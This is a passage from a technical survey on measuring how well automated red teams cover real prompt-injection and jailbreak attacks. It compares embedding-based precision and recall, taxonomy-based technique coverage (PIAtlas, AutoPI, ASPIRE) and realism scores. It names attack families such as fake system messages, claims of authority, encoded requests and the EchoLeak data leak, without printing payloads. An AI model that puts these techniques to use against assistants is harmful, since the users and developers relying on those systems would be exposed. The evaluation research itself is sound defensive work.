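Salvy and colleagues designed two new scores in response. Clipped Density changes density by capping each ball's radius at the median, capping each generated prompt's contribution to the average at 1, and dividing the result by the score that the real data gets against itself. In the toy example, the nonsense string contributes 0 and each role-play prompt contributes 1, so Clipped Density is 0.75.

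Limiting ball size can greatly change density. In the researchers' tests, the image generator RESFLOW had a density of 2.47 on CIFAR-10, the highest of 13 generators. Of the 50,000 balls around real images, 48,373 contained no generated image, while four contained more than 10,000 each. Those four were centered on unusual images, including an almost entirely gray picture of a ship and a picture of a cat on an object of nearly the same color. When the researchers limited the size of the balls, density fell to 0.00. A real log of attacks will contain similar oddities, such as a truncated message or a prompt in a rare language, and any of them could make a poor red team's prompts look realistic.

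Clipped Coverage counts the generated prompts inside each real attack's ball. A real attack gets full credit if its ball contains at least $k$ of them and partial credit if it contains fewer. The metric then rescales the average credit so that the score falls linearly as junk replaces good samples. When half of the generated prompts are junk, Clipped Coverage gives 0.5, while the formula above gives 0.87 for ordinary coverage with $k = 5$ and equal numbers of real and generated samples.

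In one run of the checks from Räisä and colleagues, Clipped Density passed 19 of the 30 criteria and density passed 17, while Clipped Coverage passed 14 and coverage passed 13. These gains are small, and seven results for the older scores had changed since the original run only because the random numbers were different. The new scores also failed both checks for general behavior on the cubes and the check with one important dimension among many.

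Salvy and colleagues dispute four of Clipped Coverage's failures. Two were near misses, with scores of 0.947 and 0.941 against a required minimum of 0.95. The other two came from a check in which the generator first reproduced all five real clusters and then added invented ones. Clipped Coverage fell as the invented clusters appeared, because the number of generated points stayed the same and fewer of them landed in each real cluster. The researchers argue that a score that takes frequency into account should fall in this case.

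Their argument is sound, but it makes Clipped Coverage a poor estimate of support recall. Suppose half of a red team's prompts reproduce P perfectly and the other half are nonsense. The red team has missed nothing, yet its Clipped Coverage is about 0.5. A developer who can run every prompt would learn more from ordinary coverage, or from removing the nonsense before calculating the score. Clipped Coverage is better for a developer who can run only a fixed number of prompts, because the nonsense would use up half the tests.

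Small families of attacks are also hard to detect. When Salvy and colleagues added images of trucks to the real set only, Clipped Coverage fell as the number of trucks grew, while Clipped Density stayed steady, as it should. But Clipped Coverage falls roughly in proportion to what is missing, so the absence of a family that makes up 2% of real attacks would lower it by only about 0.02. Its standard deviation was below 0.01 with 50,000 images and shrank with the square root of the sample size. With 2,000 attacks, the standard deviation could be five times as large, up to 0.05, so random variation could easily hide the missing family.

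### From images to text

Le Bronnec and colleagues tested the method on older language models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. For each model, they embedded 4,000 of its texts and 4,000 human texts with the last layer of GPT-2 Large. To reduce noise, they kept only the directions that accounted for 90% of the variation in the embeddings, then drew balls with a $k$ of 4. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions had higher precision and lower recall than models without this training. If the same is true of attacks, a chat model may write plausible prompts but omit many of the things real attackers do.

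They also tried the method on news articles. The reference set contained articles about world affairs and sport. One comparison set contained only world affairs, while another added business and science articles to the original two topics. The two comparison sets had almost the same MAUVE scores, but the narrow set had lower recall and the broad set had lower precision. This is good evidence that the method can detect a missing topic, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a missing attack technique, because two attacks on the same topic can use completely different techniques.

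The choice of encoder can change the result considerably. In *ACTG-ARL*, a paper on creating synthetic versions of private documents, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) calculated MAUVE for one synthetic dataset with several encoders. Two older, weaker encoders gave higher scores than a newer, stronger one. The text was the same each time, so the higher scores only meant that the weaker encoders had missed differences. Grouping the embeddings into fewer clusters also raised MAUVE, for the same reason.

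Many earlier studies had also used encoders that cut off long texts. The five encoders that Hu and colleagues list accept between 75 and 256 tokens (words or parts of words), while the documents in their two datasets averaged about 300 and 450. An encoder with a 75-token limit would discard three quarters of a typical document in the first dataset. Hu and colleagues switched to encoders with a 512-token limit, trained on scientific and medical text.

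Truncation could be worse for attacks. A long jailbreak may begin with an ordinary story and reach the request only at the end, and an injection may sit in the last paragraph of a long email. Two such texts would have the same embedding if they were identical up to the cutoff, even if the attacks differed. Evaluators can partly avoid this by embedding only the injected text and checking that the longest attack fits within the encoder's limit.

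Poor encoders tend to make a red team look better than it is, because truncating or embedding a text can remove differences between P and Q but can't create new ones. The exact overlap between the two distributions therefore stays the same or rises, as it does when an evaluator merges families. Nearest-neighbor estimates add their own errors, though, so the estimated recall can still be too low.

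An encoder that works well on one kind of data may work badly on another. Naeem and colleagues found that, for images very different from the photographs in ImageNet, a network with random weights was a better encoder than one trained on ImageNet. Encoded requests and gibberish strings are also very different from ordinary text, so an encoder that works well on news articles may embed them poorly.

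### Technique, topic and wording

Damianakis and Psounis tested directly whether embeddings group prompt injections by technique. They embedded their 4,663 labeled benchmark templates, which leave out the attacker's request, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and with F2LLM, a 14-billion-parameter encoder. They ran F2LLM both with and without an instruction to represent how a prompt is constructed instead of what it asks for. They then sorted the embeddings into 33 clusters, the number of techniques in the labels, and compared the clusters with the 631 combinations of classes and techniques.

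To measure agreement, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for a perfect match.

| Grouping | AMI with the technique labels |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.261 |
| F2LLM | 0.363 |
| Source benchmark, with no embedding | 0.40 |
| F2LLM with the instruction | 0.514 |

The instruction helped. Without it, both encoders did worse than grouping the templates by the benchmark they came from. Part of the benefit depended on ASB, the benchmark with 2,000 very similar templates. With ASB excluded, F2LLM with the instruction scored 0.37, compared with 0.32 for grouping by benchmark.

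Errors in the labels may explain a little of the remaining disagreement. Two runs of the labeling model agreed on techniques with an F1 score of 0.97 (identical labels would score 1), and the model's labels scored 0.92 against Damianakis's own. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that the embeddings are the main limit.

The researchers also compared pairs of templates, using ten broader clusters from the encoder with the instruction, and labeling errors are even less likely to explain these results. Within a benchmark, two templates with identical technique sets shared a cluster in 98% of cases, and two with different sets did so in 39%. Across benchmarks, templates with identical technique sets shared a cluster in only 0.3% of cases, against 15% for random pairs. One cluster contained 800 templates from ASB, and another contained 738 templates mainly from the benchmarks TaskTracker and SEP.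 The same two techniques dominated both clusters, but the benchmarks worded them differently.

The comparison with random pairs somewhat exaggerates the problem. The sizes of the ten clusters show that 15% is the rate for any two of the 4,663 templates, including two from the same benchmark, which often have similar wording. Random pairs from different benchmarks would be a fairer comparison, and their rate must be lower. But an encoder that recognized techniques would put most of the matching pairs in the same cluster, and only 0.3% were. The 98% is also less impressive than it looks, because many ASB templates with the same techniques are almost identical apart from the name of a tool.

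Real attacks and generated prompts, like two benchmarks, have different authors and usually different styles. A red team could therefore use every technique in P and still have a recall close to zero because its attacker model writes more neatly than people do. Recall can also be too high. Suppose real attackers use fake system messages to make an assistant forward invoices, while a red team only claims that the request is urgent. If both sets of prompts are mostly about invoices, their embeddings may be close together, and recall may be high even though the red team never tried the real attackers' technique.

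Sharing a cluster differs from falling inside a nearest-neighbor ball, so these percentages can't predict the size of either error. They do show that removing the attacker's request and instructing the encoder were not enough to make distance depend mainly on technique. Training an encoder on technique labels might work better, but that would require the labeling that embeddings were supposed to avoid, and the encoder might not recognize techniques missing from its training data.

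### Checks on the evaluator's own data

An evaluator can measure many of these problems before scoring a red team. The simplest check is to split P at random into two halves and score one half against the other as if a red team had written it. The result is the highest score a red team could reasonably expect. If the two halves have a recall of 0.78 against each other, a red team with a recall of 0.75 has done very well. The red team's sample should be the same size as each half. All attacks by one person should go into the same half, because near-copies on both sides would inflate the highest expected score.

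A second split, by source, shows how much the score depends on style. An evaluator could compare attacks from two competitions, using samples with the same mix of techniques. If their recall against each other is only 0.10, a red team's recall of 0.10 is no evidence that the team missed any techniques. The evaluator could also ask a model to reword half of P without changing the techniques, which should hardly lower recall if the score doesn't depend on style.

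The evaluator should also remove one family of attacks on purpose and check that recall falls. This requires labels for only that family, not all of P. Suppose 15% of real attacks use encoded requests, and two random halves of P have a recall of 0.78. After the evaluator deletes every encoded request from the half that stands in for the red team, recall should fall to about 0.78 × 0.85, or 0.66. If it falls only to 0.77, the encoder is placing encoded requests too close to other attacks, and the evaluator can't use recall to detect that a red team has missed them. Repeating the test with smaller families shows how large a gap must be for the evaluator to detect it.

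An experiment with music shows how small the change can be. Salvy and colleagues split a large collection of tracks into two random sets, and Clipped Coverage was 0.998. When they instead split the collection by genre, so that the sets shared no listed genre, Clipped Coverage fell only to 0.875. They attribute the small drop to tracks that belong to several genres, which is plausible, and most real attacks likewise combine several techniques. An evaluator who saw only the 0.875 score would have little reason to suspect that the two sets had no listed genre in common.

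The evaluator can check whether outliers inflate recall by adding a few nonsense strings to the generated half. If recall rises, they can use coverage instead or remove the isolated prompts.

Finally, the evaluator should repeat these checks with several encoders and several values of $k$. The best encoder is the one that detects the planted family and is unaffected by the rewording, even if it gives the red team a lower score. Choosing it before seeing the red team's results prevents a developer from picking whichever encoder gives the highest scores. If several encoders pass the checks but give the red team recalls of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, the evaluator should report that range. Similar recalls are more reassuring, but only if the encoders have passed, because encoders that all group prompts by topic and wording could give the same wrong answer.

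## Counting coverage over a list of attack techniques

An evaluator who doesn't trust embeddings to recognize techniques can instead fix a list of attack types, label each generated prompt with the entries it matches, and report category coverage, the share of entries that the red team reached. This requires no sample of real attacks, and developers can see which listed techniques the red team missed. But the score depends on who wrote the list, how finely they divided it, and what the evaluator counts as reaching an entry.

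### AutoPI's technique counts

Damianakis and Psounis published AutoPI, a red-teaming system, in November 2026. It uses PIAtlas, their classification of prompt injections, both to search for attacks and to score them. The version of PIAtlas they used has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. In each scenario, AutoPI first tries a standard injection. An attacker model then writes one injection for each sub-technique and, if these fail, rewrites each one up to three times, using a judge's explanation of what went wrong. AutoPI stops at its first success in a scenario, or after 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts.

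A technique counts as covered if at least one successful injection against the target uses it, anywhere in the benchmark. The researchers used the same procedure to label the first success in each scenario for every attacker they compared. Three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 read the text without knowing who wrote it or what technique the writer intended, and a label counted if two of the three runs agreed. Ignoring the intended technique was important because, when the researchers checked 132 of the sweep's successes, only 73% showed the sub-technique that the attacker model was supposed to use.

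The experiment compared AutoPI with three other attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat assistants, with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The other attackers were PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies; CtH, a model trained by reinforcement learning; and AutoDojo, which uses a language model to improve its injections. AutoDojo doesn't support the office scenarios, so its success rate isn't comparable with the others.

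| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 43% | 6 of 6 | 31 of 34 (91%) | 78 of 132 (59%) |
| PIMiner | 65% | 6 of 6 | 22 of 34 (65%) | 48 of 132 (36%) |
| CtH | 87% | 6 of 6 | 21 of 34 (62%) | 38 of 132 (29%) |
| AutoDojo | – | 5 of 6 | 21 of 34 (62%) | 38 of 132 (29%) |
| AutoPI, rewriting the standard injection only | 68% | 5 of 6 | 20 of 34 (59%) | 35 of 132 (27%) |

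CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full sweep but used far fewer techniques, and over 99% of CtH's successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI also broke more scenarios with fewer techniques when it skipped the sweep and only rewrote the standard injection.

Category coverage falls as the list of techniques becomes more detailed. With the same successful injections, AutoPI's full sweep covers 100%, 91% or 59% of the categories, depending on the level of the list. The six classes are too broad to distinguish AutoPI from PIMiner or CtH, so "full coverage" means little without the length of the list.

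Coverage also depends on the target, because only successes count. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant model, AutoPI's full sweep worked through the same list but broke 6 of 97 scenarios and covered nine techniques. The researchers also used a stricter rule here, counting a label only if all three runs agreed. The low score mostly reflects the target's resistance rather than a narrow search. Evaluators who want to know how broad a red team is should label its failed prompts too. A hundred failed attempts at a technique give the developer some evidence that the target resists it, which the developer lacks if the red team never tried it.

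### Credit for a single success

PIMiner and CtH each had one success that used scenario framing, such as a fictional setting, and AutoDojo had none. That one success, out of nearly 800 for CtH, raises coverage from five classes to all six. It shows that this kind of attack can work on the target, but it barely tests a class with four techniques. AutoPI's full sweep had 16 successes in this class and used all four techniques.

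A single success may also be a labeling error. Suppose the labeling procedure wrongly assigns a particular technique to one text in a thousand. An attacker with 788 successes that never used the technique would still get credit for it with probability $1 - 0.999^{788} \approx 0.55$. Requiring two successes would reduce this to 0.19. Such errors favor attackers with many successes, so they probably don't explain AutoPI's lead. Safety filters on the labeling model may have helped AutoPI a little. They blocked some texts, which removed 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of CtH's from the count, but at most three scenarios from any other run.

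Attackers with more successes also have more chances to reach each entry. Damianakis and Psounis therefore compared the attackers at equal sample sizes by averaging over random subsets of their successes. If an attacker has $N$ successes and $n_i$ of them use technique $i$, the expected number of techniques in a subset of $k$ is

$$\sum_i \left[1 - \binom{N-n_i}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}\right].$$

With 98 successes each, AutoPI's full sweep covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5 because many of the techniques it reached were rare among its successes. A technique that appears once in 400 successes has a 25% chance of appearing in a random sample of 98.

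The order reversed on IPI Arena, a set of 41 scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. With eight successes each, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI covered 8.8. PIMiner's injections combined about five techniques each, while AutoPI's averaged fewer than two, so PIMiner collected technique labels faster. PIMiner also led on AgentDojo when the results were cut to eight successes, and AutoPI led there only from about 60. A comparison at one sample size can therefore mislead, and a curve of coverage across several sizes would be better.

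### Searching and scoring with the same list

AutoPI gives its attacker model a definition of each sub-technique before it writes, and the labeling model uses the same definitions. AutoPI could therefore score well because it writes clear examples of listed techniques, while another attacker gets no credit for a technique that isn't on the list. Hiding the intended techniques from the labeling model prevents automatic credit but doesn't remove this advantage.

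Damianakis and Psounis checked for circularity by measuring diversity without the list. They replaced each attacker's goal with a placeholder, embedded the successful injections, and calculated the average distance between them. With the instructed F2LLM encoder, the average distance was 0.47 for AutoPI's full sweep and 0.45 for PIMiner. With a second encoder and no instruction, PIMiner had the higher average. When they left out scenarios that the standard injection could already break, AutoPI had the higher average with both encoders.

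These results make it unlikely that AutoPI's variety is only an artifact of the labels, but they only weakly support the size of its lead. The instructed encoder isn't fully independent either, because the researchers chose it in their earlier work partly for its agreement with PIAtlas labels. A better check would score all the attackers on a list that none of them used in their search. Damianakis and Psounis say another taxonomy would give different coverage values, but they haven't yet run AutoPI with one.

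AutoPI had the highest coverage of the four attackers, but it missed three techniques that at least one of the others used successfully. Together, the four covered all 34. A developer who relied on AutoPI alone would have missed working attacks.

### Combinations

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts combinations instead of single techniques. Its system looks for weaknesses in an agent by choosing a harmful consequence, a method of manipulation and an environment for the injection, such as a calendar. Each distinct combination that succeeds at least once counts as one vulnerability. A test succeeds only if the consequence occurs and the record of the agent's actions links it to the injected text.

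ASPIRE has one component that explores new combinations and another that exploits promising ones. The ASPIRE paper gives the same figures that Damianakis and Psounis cite for each component alone. Exploiting alone had the higher ASR but found only 24 vulnerabilities, compared with 81 for exploring alone. Using both components raised the ASR to 52.4% and the count to 96. Exploiting alone found few vulnerabilities partly because that version was designed to work only on candidates from an initial review of the agent's tools.

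The count of 96 has no natural denominator. The vulnerabilities include 43 consequences, 6 methods and 40 environments, which could be combined in 10,320 ways, but many combinations are impossible. ASPIRE also adds new consequences to its list as it searches, so the list grows with its findings. A system that divided "unauthorized payment" into three consequences could triple part of its count without finding anything new. The researchers reported shares where they had fixed lists. Successful attacks used 60 of the 61 tools that read outside content, but only 52 of the 90 tools that take actions.

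Counting combinations can also change the ranking of defenses. On AgentDojo, a detector called PI-Guard reduced ASPIRE's success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while a defense called MELON reduced it only to 51.0%. But across AgentDojo and a second benchmark, MELON removed 18 of the 96 vulnerabilities and PI-Guard removed 12. All six methods still worked against each defense, so counting methods alone would have shown no improvement from either.

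A red team can reach every entry on its lists and still miss many combinations. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a red-teaming system that, in its first 500 successful attacks, reached all 9 risk categories and all 12 strategies on its lists, which make 108 combinations. The system covered more than 95 of these with attacks that began in the agent's internal state, but only a little over 65 with attacks from the outside environment, leaving about 40% without a successful attack from outside.

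The gap is probably much larger for AutoPI. Its 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs, and the experiments targeted only one sub-technique per injection. PIMiner reached 48 sub-techniques, so it covered at most 1,128 pairs, or 13%. AutoPI reached 78, for a maximum of 35%, but its sweep injections had only about two labels each, so the true figure must be far lower. Testing every pair would take 65 times as many prompts as testing every sub-technique once. A more practical list would include only combinations that real attackers use or that seem especially likely to defeat a defense.

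### An audit of benchmarks

Category coverage can also reveal gaps in benchmarks. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers. Merging different names for the same attack, including 29 names for one well-known method, left 2,521 attacks. They sorted these into a list of 507 types, 106 of which they had added themselves because no paper in the collection mentioned them.

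The researchers then placed each attack type in a 24-cell matrix. The rows are the attacker's targets, based on a standard method of threat modeling. The columns are techniques, grouped by the defense they get past. For example, obfuscation gets past input filters, and persuasion gets past safety training. The table gives the number of attack types in each cell. Bold marks the cells that at least one of three main benchmarks tests.

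| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio or video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safety training | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking systems and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Stealing information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, a benchmark for jailbreaks, covers the four bold cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test injections against agents, both cover the other two. HarmBench has no cells in common with either of them, but they overlap with each other, although the paper describes all three benchmarks as having no cells in common. Together the three cover 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench includes only a few methods in two of its cells, and without those two, coverage is 4 of 24, or 17%.

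If every attack type counts equally instead, the six cells contain 409 of the 507 types, or 81%. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because the number of types in a cell mostly reflects how much researchers have studied it. This is a good objection to the 81%, but counting cells equally doesn't measure danger any better. Some attacks on model internals, for example, require access to the model's weights, so they matter little to a company whose customers can only send prompts.

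The finding that none of the benchmarks tests service disruption is more useful than either percentage, because it doesn't depend on the weights. The researchers cite an attack that made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A benchmark that only looks for harmful content would record no failure. Three other benchmarks they examined didn't test for service disruption either.

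The choice of list also affects how similar two benchmarks seem. AgentDojo and InjecAgent each cover 2 of the 24 cells in this matrix, or 8%, but AgentDojo covers 67% of PIAtlas's classes and InjecAgent covers 33%. The matrix puts all of their attacks in the indirect injection column, while PIAtlas does not classify attacks by how they are delivered.

Finer divisions are also harder to apply consistently, so although a longer list shows more gaps, more of them may be classification errors. When two experts independently classified 115 attacks for the audit, they agreed on the cell for 86% of them but on the exact type for only 70%.

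### Attacks missing from the list

Category coverage can reach 100% only because someone decided where the list ends, and that list can easily omit a known attack. For example, the audit found no attack type in the matrix cell for stealing information through indirect injection, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for it. This attack has also affected real products. In EchoLeak, one of the incidents that Damianakis and Psounis classified, an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. A red team guided only by the 507 types could have skipped this attack and still scored 100%.

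Older lists have similar gaps. Damianakis and Psounis compared 29 earlier classification schemes in detail and found that only 8 had a category for structural spoofing, which means faking a system message or other trusted source. About three quarters of the LLMail-Inject templates do this, but a red team could have covered every entry in most of these schemes without trying it.

PIAtlas includes structural spoofing, but its labeling rules could hide other omissions. Every injection gives some instruction, so one that fits no other class is labeled as instruction manipulation. An injection that worked in an entirely new way could therefore be counted under a class that is already covered. A new class must also appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents before it is added. This keeps one-off tricks off the list, but the list will lag behind attackers.

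Evaluators can reduce this problem by adding an "unlisted" label and reporting how often they use it. Iyer and colleagues gave their classifier this option. They reviewed by hand the 161 of 2,521 attacks it failed to place and concluded that none was a new type. If the unlisted share is large, the list needs more entries. A small share is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because the prompts being labeled may come from red teams that used the same list.

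Lists also need frequent updates. Iyer and colleagues extracted attack mentions from papers in the first half of 2026, and 20% of those mentions were of attacks that the papers presented as new, although many were variations on known types. Updates make scores from different dates hard to compare. If PIAtlas gained ten techniques, AutoPI's coverage would fall from 31 of 34 (91%) to 31 of 44 (70%) without any change in its attacks. Evaluators should name the version of the list and rescore old results whenever they update it.

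### When category coverage and recall disagree

Even a complete list has no information about how often attackers use each entry. If real attackers use technique $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the red team has used it and 0 otherwise, then for a list of $K$ techniques

$$\text{category coverage} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i c_i, \qquad \text{recall} = \sum_i p_i c_i.$$

The share of techniques a red team covers is guaranteed to equal the share of real attacks it covers only if attackers use every technique equally often. Suppose a list has ten techniques and each real attack uses exactly one of them. Red team D concentrates on the three most common techniques, while red team E uses all but the two most common.

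| Technique | Share of real attacks | Red team D | Red team E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain override of earlier instructions | 40% | Yes | No |
| Claim of authority | 30% | Yes | No |
| Fake system message | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Seven rarer techniques | 20% in total | None | All seven |
| **Category coverage** | | **30%** | **80%** |
| **Recall** | | **0.80** | **0.30** |

E scores much higher than D on category coverage and much lower on recall. Now suppose a quarter of real attacks use techniques that aren't on the list, and the listed techniques stay in the same proportions to one another. Category coverage doesn't change. D's recall is now between 0.60, if it matches none of the unlisted attacks, and 0.85, if it matches them all. E's is between 0.23 and 0.48.

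AutoDojo's class-level results show a similar difference with real data. It covered five of the six PIAtlas classes (83%), missing only scenario framing. Like the earlier example of a red team with that gap, it has a recall of 0.96 against the LLMail-Inject templates and 0.86 against the benchmark templates under the strict matcher, but its category coverage is 83% in both cases.

Recall better estimates how much of current attack traffic a test resembles. Category coverage is more useful when nobody knows how frequent each technique is, or when the frequencies are likely to change. If a developer blocks the two techniques that make up 70% of real attacks in the example, attackers will probably move to others, and E's prompts will be more useful than D's. Damianakis and Psounis designed their measure for this kind of worst case, since one working technique is enough to break a target. The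 developer should publish the result for each technique along with the total, so that anyone with a better estimate of the frequencies can calculate recall.

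## Why realism and diversity scores do not measure precision and recall

Researchers often report how realistic a red team's prompts are and how much they vary. Most of these scores don't use real attacks, so they don't measure precision and recall, though they look similar. A realism score usually compares the generated prompts with ordinary text, and a diversity score compares them with one another. A red team can therefore do well on both without writing anything that resembles a real attack.

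### Policies and topics in Jailbreak-Zero

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports ASR and three other scores, under the names coverage, diversity and fidelity. Its system gives an attacker model a written safety policy, asks for thousands of prompts that would make a target model violate it, and keeps the ones that work. In the main experiments, the attacker was Gemma 3 27B and the target was Llama 3.1 8B. The policies were the 14 that come with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and they cover topics such as violent crimes, defamation and privacy.

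Policy coverage is the share of policies for which the red team finds enough different successful prompts within a fixed budget. For $K$ policies in one language,

$$\text{policy coverage} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{p=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[x_p > N],$$

where $x_p$ is the number of unique successes for policy $p$. With a budget of 10,000 prompts and $N$ set to 1,000, the red team covers a policy if its ASR, after removing near-copies, is above 10%. A prompt succeeds only if all five of the target's sampled replies break the policy.

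This is a kind of category coverage, but the categories are harms instead of techniques, so a red team could cover all 14 policies with one technique, such as putting every request inside the same fictional story. Because of the threshold, 900 different working prompts for a policy add nothing to the score. Unlike recall, the score depends on the target model. The same prompts covered 9 of the 14 policies on Llama 3.1 8B and 11 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

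Hu and colleagues measure diversity as the average number of topics per policy among up to 1,000 successful prompts. To find the topics, they embed the prompts and group them with DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins texts lying within a chosen distance of each other. A large distance puts almost all the prompts in one cluster, while a small one leaves most of them on their own. When the researchers varied the distance, the number of topics changed, but an attacker trained for diversity always produced more topics than one trained only for success. The ranking of the two attackers is therefore much better supported than either one's topic count.

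The topic count also depends on the target, because it includes only successful prompts. The untrained attacker's count fell from 196.1 to 165.3 over two rounds of safety training for the target, although the attacker had not changed.

### Fidelity and perplexity

Fidelity comes closest to precision in name. It uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model $\pi$. For a text of $n$ tokens,

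$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log \pi(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. Hu and colleagues took GPT-2, a small older language model, and trained it further on user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then divided the perplexity of those user prompts by the perplexity of the red team's prompts:

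$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{p=1}^{K}\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{user}}}{\text{PPL}_p}.$$

The untrained attacker's fidelity was 0.475, so GPT-2 found its prompts roughly twice as surprising as those of real users.

However, most ShareGPT users are not attackers, so an encoded request copied from a real jailbreak would probably have lower fidelity than a polite question about cooking. ShareGPT is a reasonable reference for estimating how often a product would misbehave in live traffic, as Hu and colleagues suggest, but not for measuring precision, which depends on whether the prompts look like attacks.

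Training GPT-2 on real attacks would fix the reference but leave another problem. Ignoring differences in length, the average surprise of the red team's prompts is

$$-\sum_x Q(x)\log\pi(x) = H(Q) + \text{KL}(Q\|\pi),$$

where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of Q, a measure of how varied the prompts are. A red team can lower the total by becoming more like the reference, which reduces the KL term, or simply by repeating itself, which reduces the entropy.

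Suppose users write only four distinct prompts, with shares of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, and treat each prompt as a single token. A model that has learned these shares has a perplexity of $2^{1.75} = 3.36$ on the users' prompts. A red team that writes the prompts in the same shares has the same perplexity, so its fidelity is 1. A red team that writes the most common prompt every time has a perplexity of 2, so its fidelity is 3.36/2 = 1.68. The repetitive red team gets the higher score, although its recall is 0.50.

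Hu and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they replaced GPT-2 with Gemma 3 270M. Their results are therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of GPT-2, but changing the model can't solve either problem. They present their metrics as a proof of concept and don't claim that their settings are the best.

### Trade-offs between the scores

Hu and colleagues also measured what happens to the other scores when they improve one of them.

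| Attacker | Policies covered | Average ASR | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, steered toward user prompts | 8 of 14 | 12.6% | 175.9 | 0.498 |
| Untrained, asked for new topics | 8 of 14 | 16.3% | 225.3 | 0.474 |
| Trained for success | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and diversity | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
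| Trained for success and fidelity | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

Steering mixes the attacker's next-token probabilities with those of a model trained on user prompts, which had a weight of 20% here. It raised fidelity slightly and reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by two fifths. Training for success had a much larger effect, more than doubling ASR but reducing both the number of topics and fidelity.

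Increasing diversity lowered ASR less. When the researchers removed similar examples from the training data, the number of topics nearly doubled and ASR fell by only 3.7 percentage points. Adding training for fidelity then lowered ASR by another 4.1 points and reduced the number of topics by about 25.

The paper describes the combined attacker as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no score could rise without another falling. The table shows only that this attacker beats the untrained one on every score. The table also can't show whether precision or recall improved, because the extra topics could match real attacks that the untrained attacker missed, or requests that no real attacker makes.

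### Attackers that narrow as they improve

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked an attacker's diversity throughout training to try to reproduce a loss of diversity that Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues had reported earlier that year. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reinforcement learning against Phi-4-mini, which was learning to refuse its attacks. The attacker was rewarded only for successful attacks.

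At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviors from AdvBench, a public benchmark. Let $d_b$ be the average embedding distance between the attacks for behavior $b$. Tava's score, Attack Diversity Retention, compares the trained attacker with the untrained one:

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}.$$

Comparing attacks on the same behavior keeps the topic roughly constant, so this score should reflect technique and wording better than a count of topics does. The score covers 25 behaviors and excludes one for which the untrained model produced too few valid attacks.

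After 12 rounds, the three runs had scores of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, and the attackers had lost almost two fifths of their spread. Over the same rounds, the share of behaviors on which the first attack worked against the original target rose from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%.

Some of the loss comes from longer attacks, whose embeddings tend to lie closer together. Attacks roughly doubled in length in two of the runs. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the scores were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The experiment's design also limits how far the result generalizes. All three runs used the same behaviors, Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, and no run used a different reward or a fixed target to show what caused the narrowing. But spread fell for at least 22 of the 25 behaviors in every run, so a few unusual behaviors can't explain the drop.

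The timing of the measurement mattered too. In one run, spread rose to 1.66 times its starting value after two updates, then fell. An evaluator who measured it only after the second update would have concluded that training made the attacker more diverse.

Tava's first and third runs also had almost the same spread, 0.64 and 0.62, but used different mixes of techniques. Tava labeled each successful training attack with the closest of seven descriptions. By the last update, 79% of successes in the first run used hypothetical framing, such as a story or thought experiment. In the third run, 32% did, another 30% used an invented backstory, and most of the rest were divided between two other techniques. The labels come from the same encoder as the spread and nobody checked them by hand, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. If the real attacks in P were mostly backstories, the two attackers'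 overlap with them could be very different.

OpenAI had a similar problem in early experiments on GPT‑Red, where attackers trained against a single defender often converged on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore used a varied population of defenders, including some highly robust to different kinds of attack, so that an attacker could no longer succeed with one strong trick.

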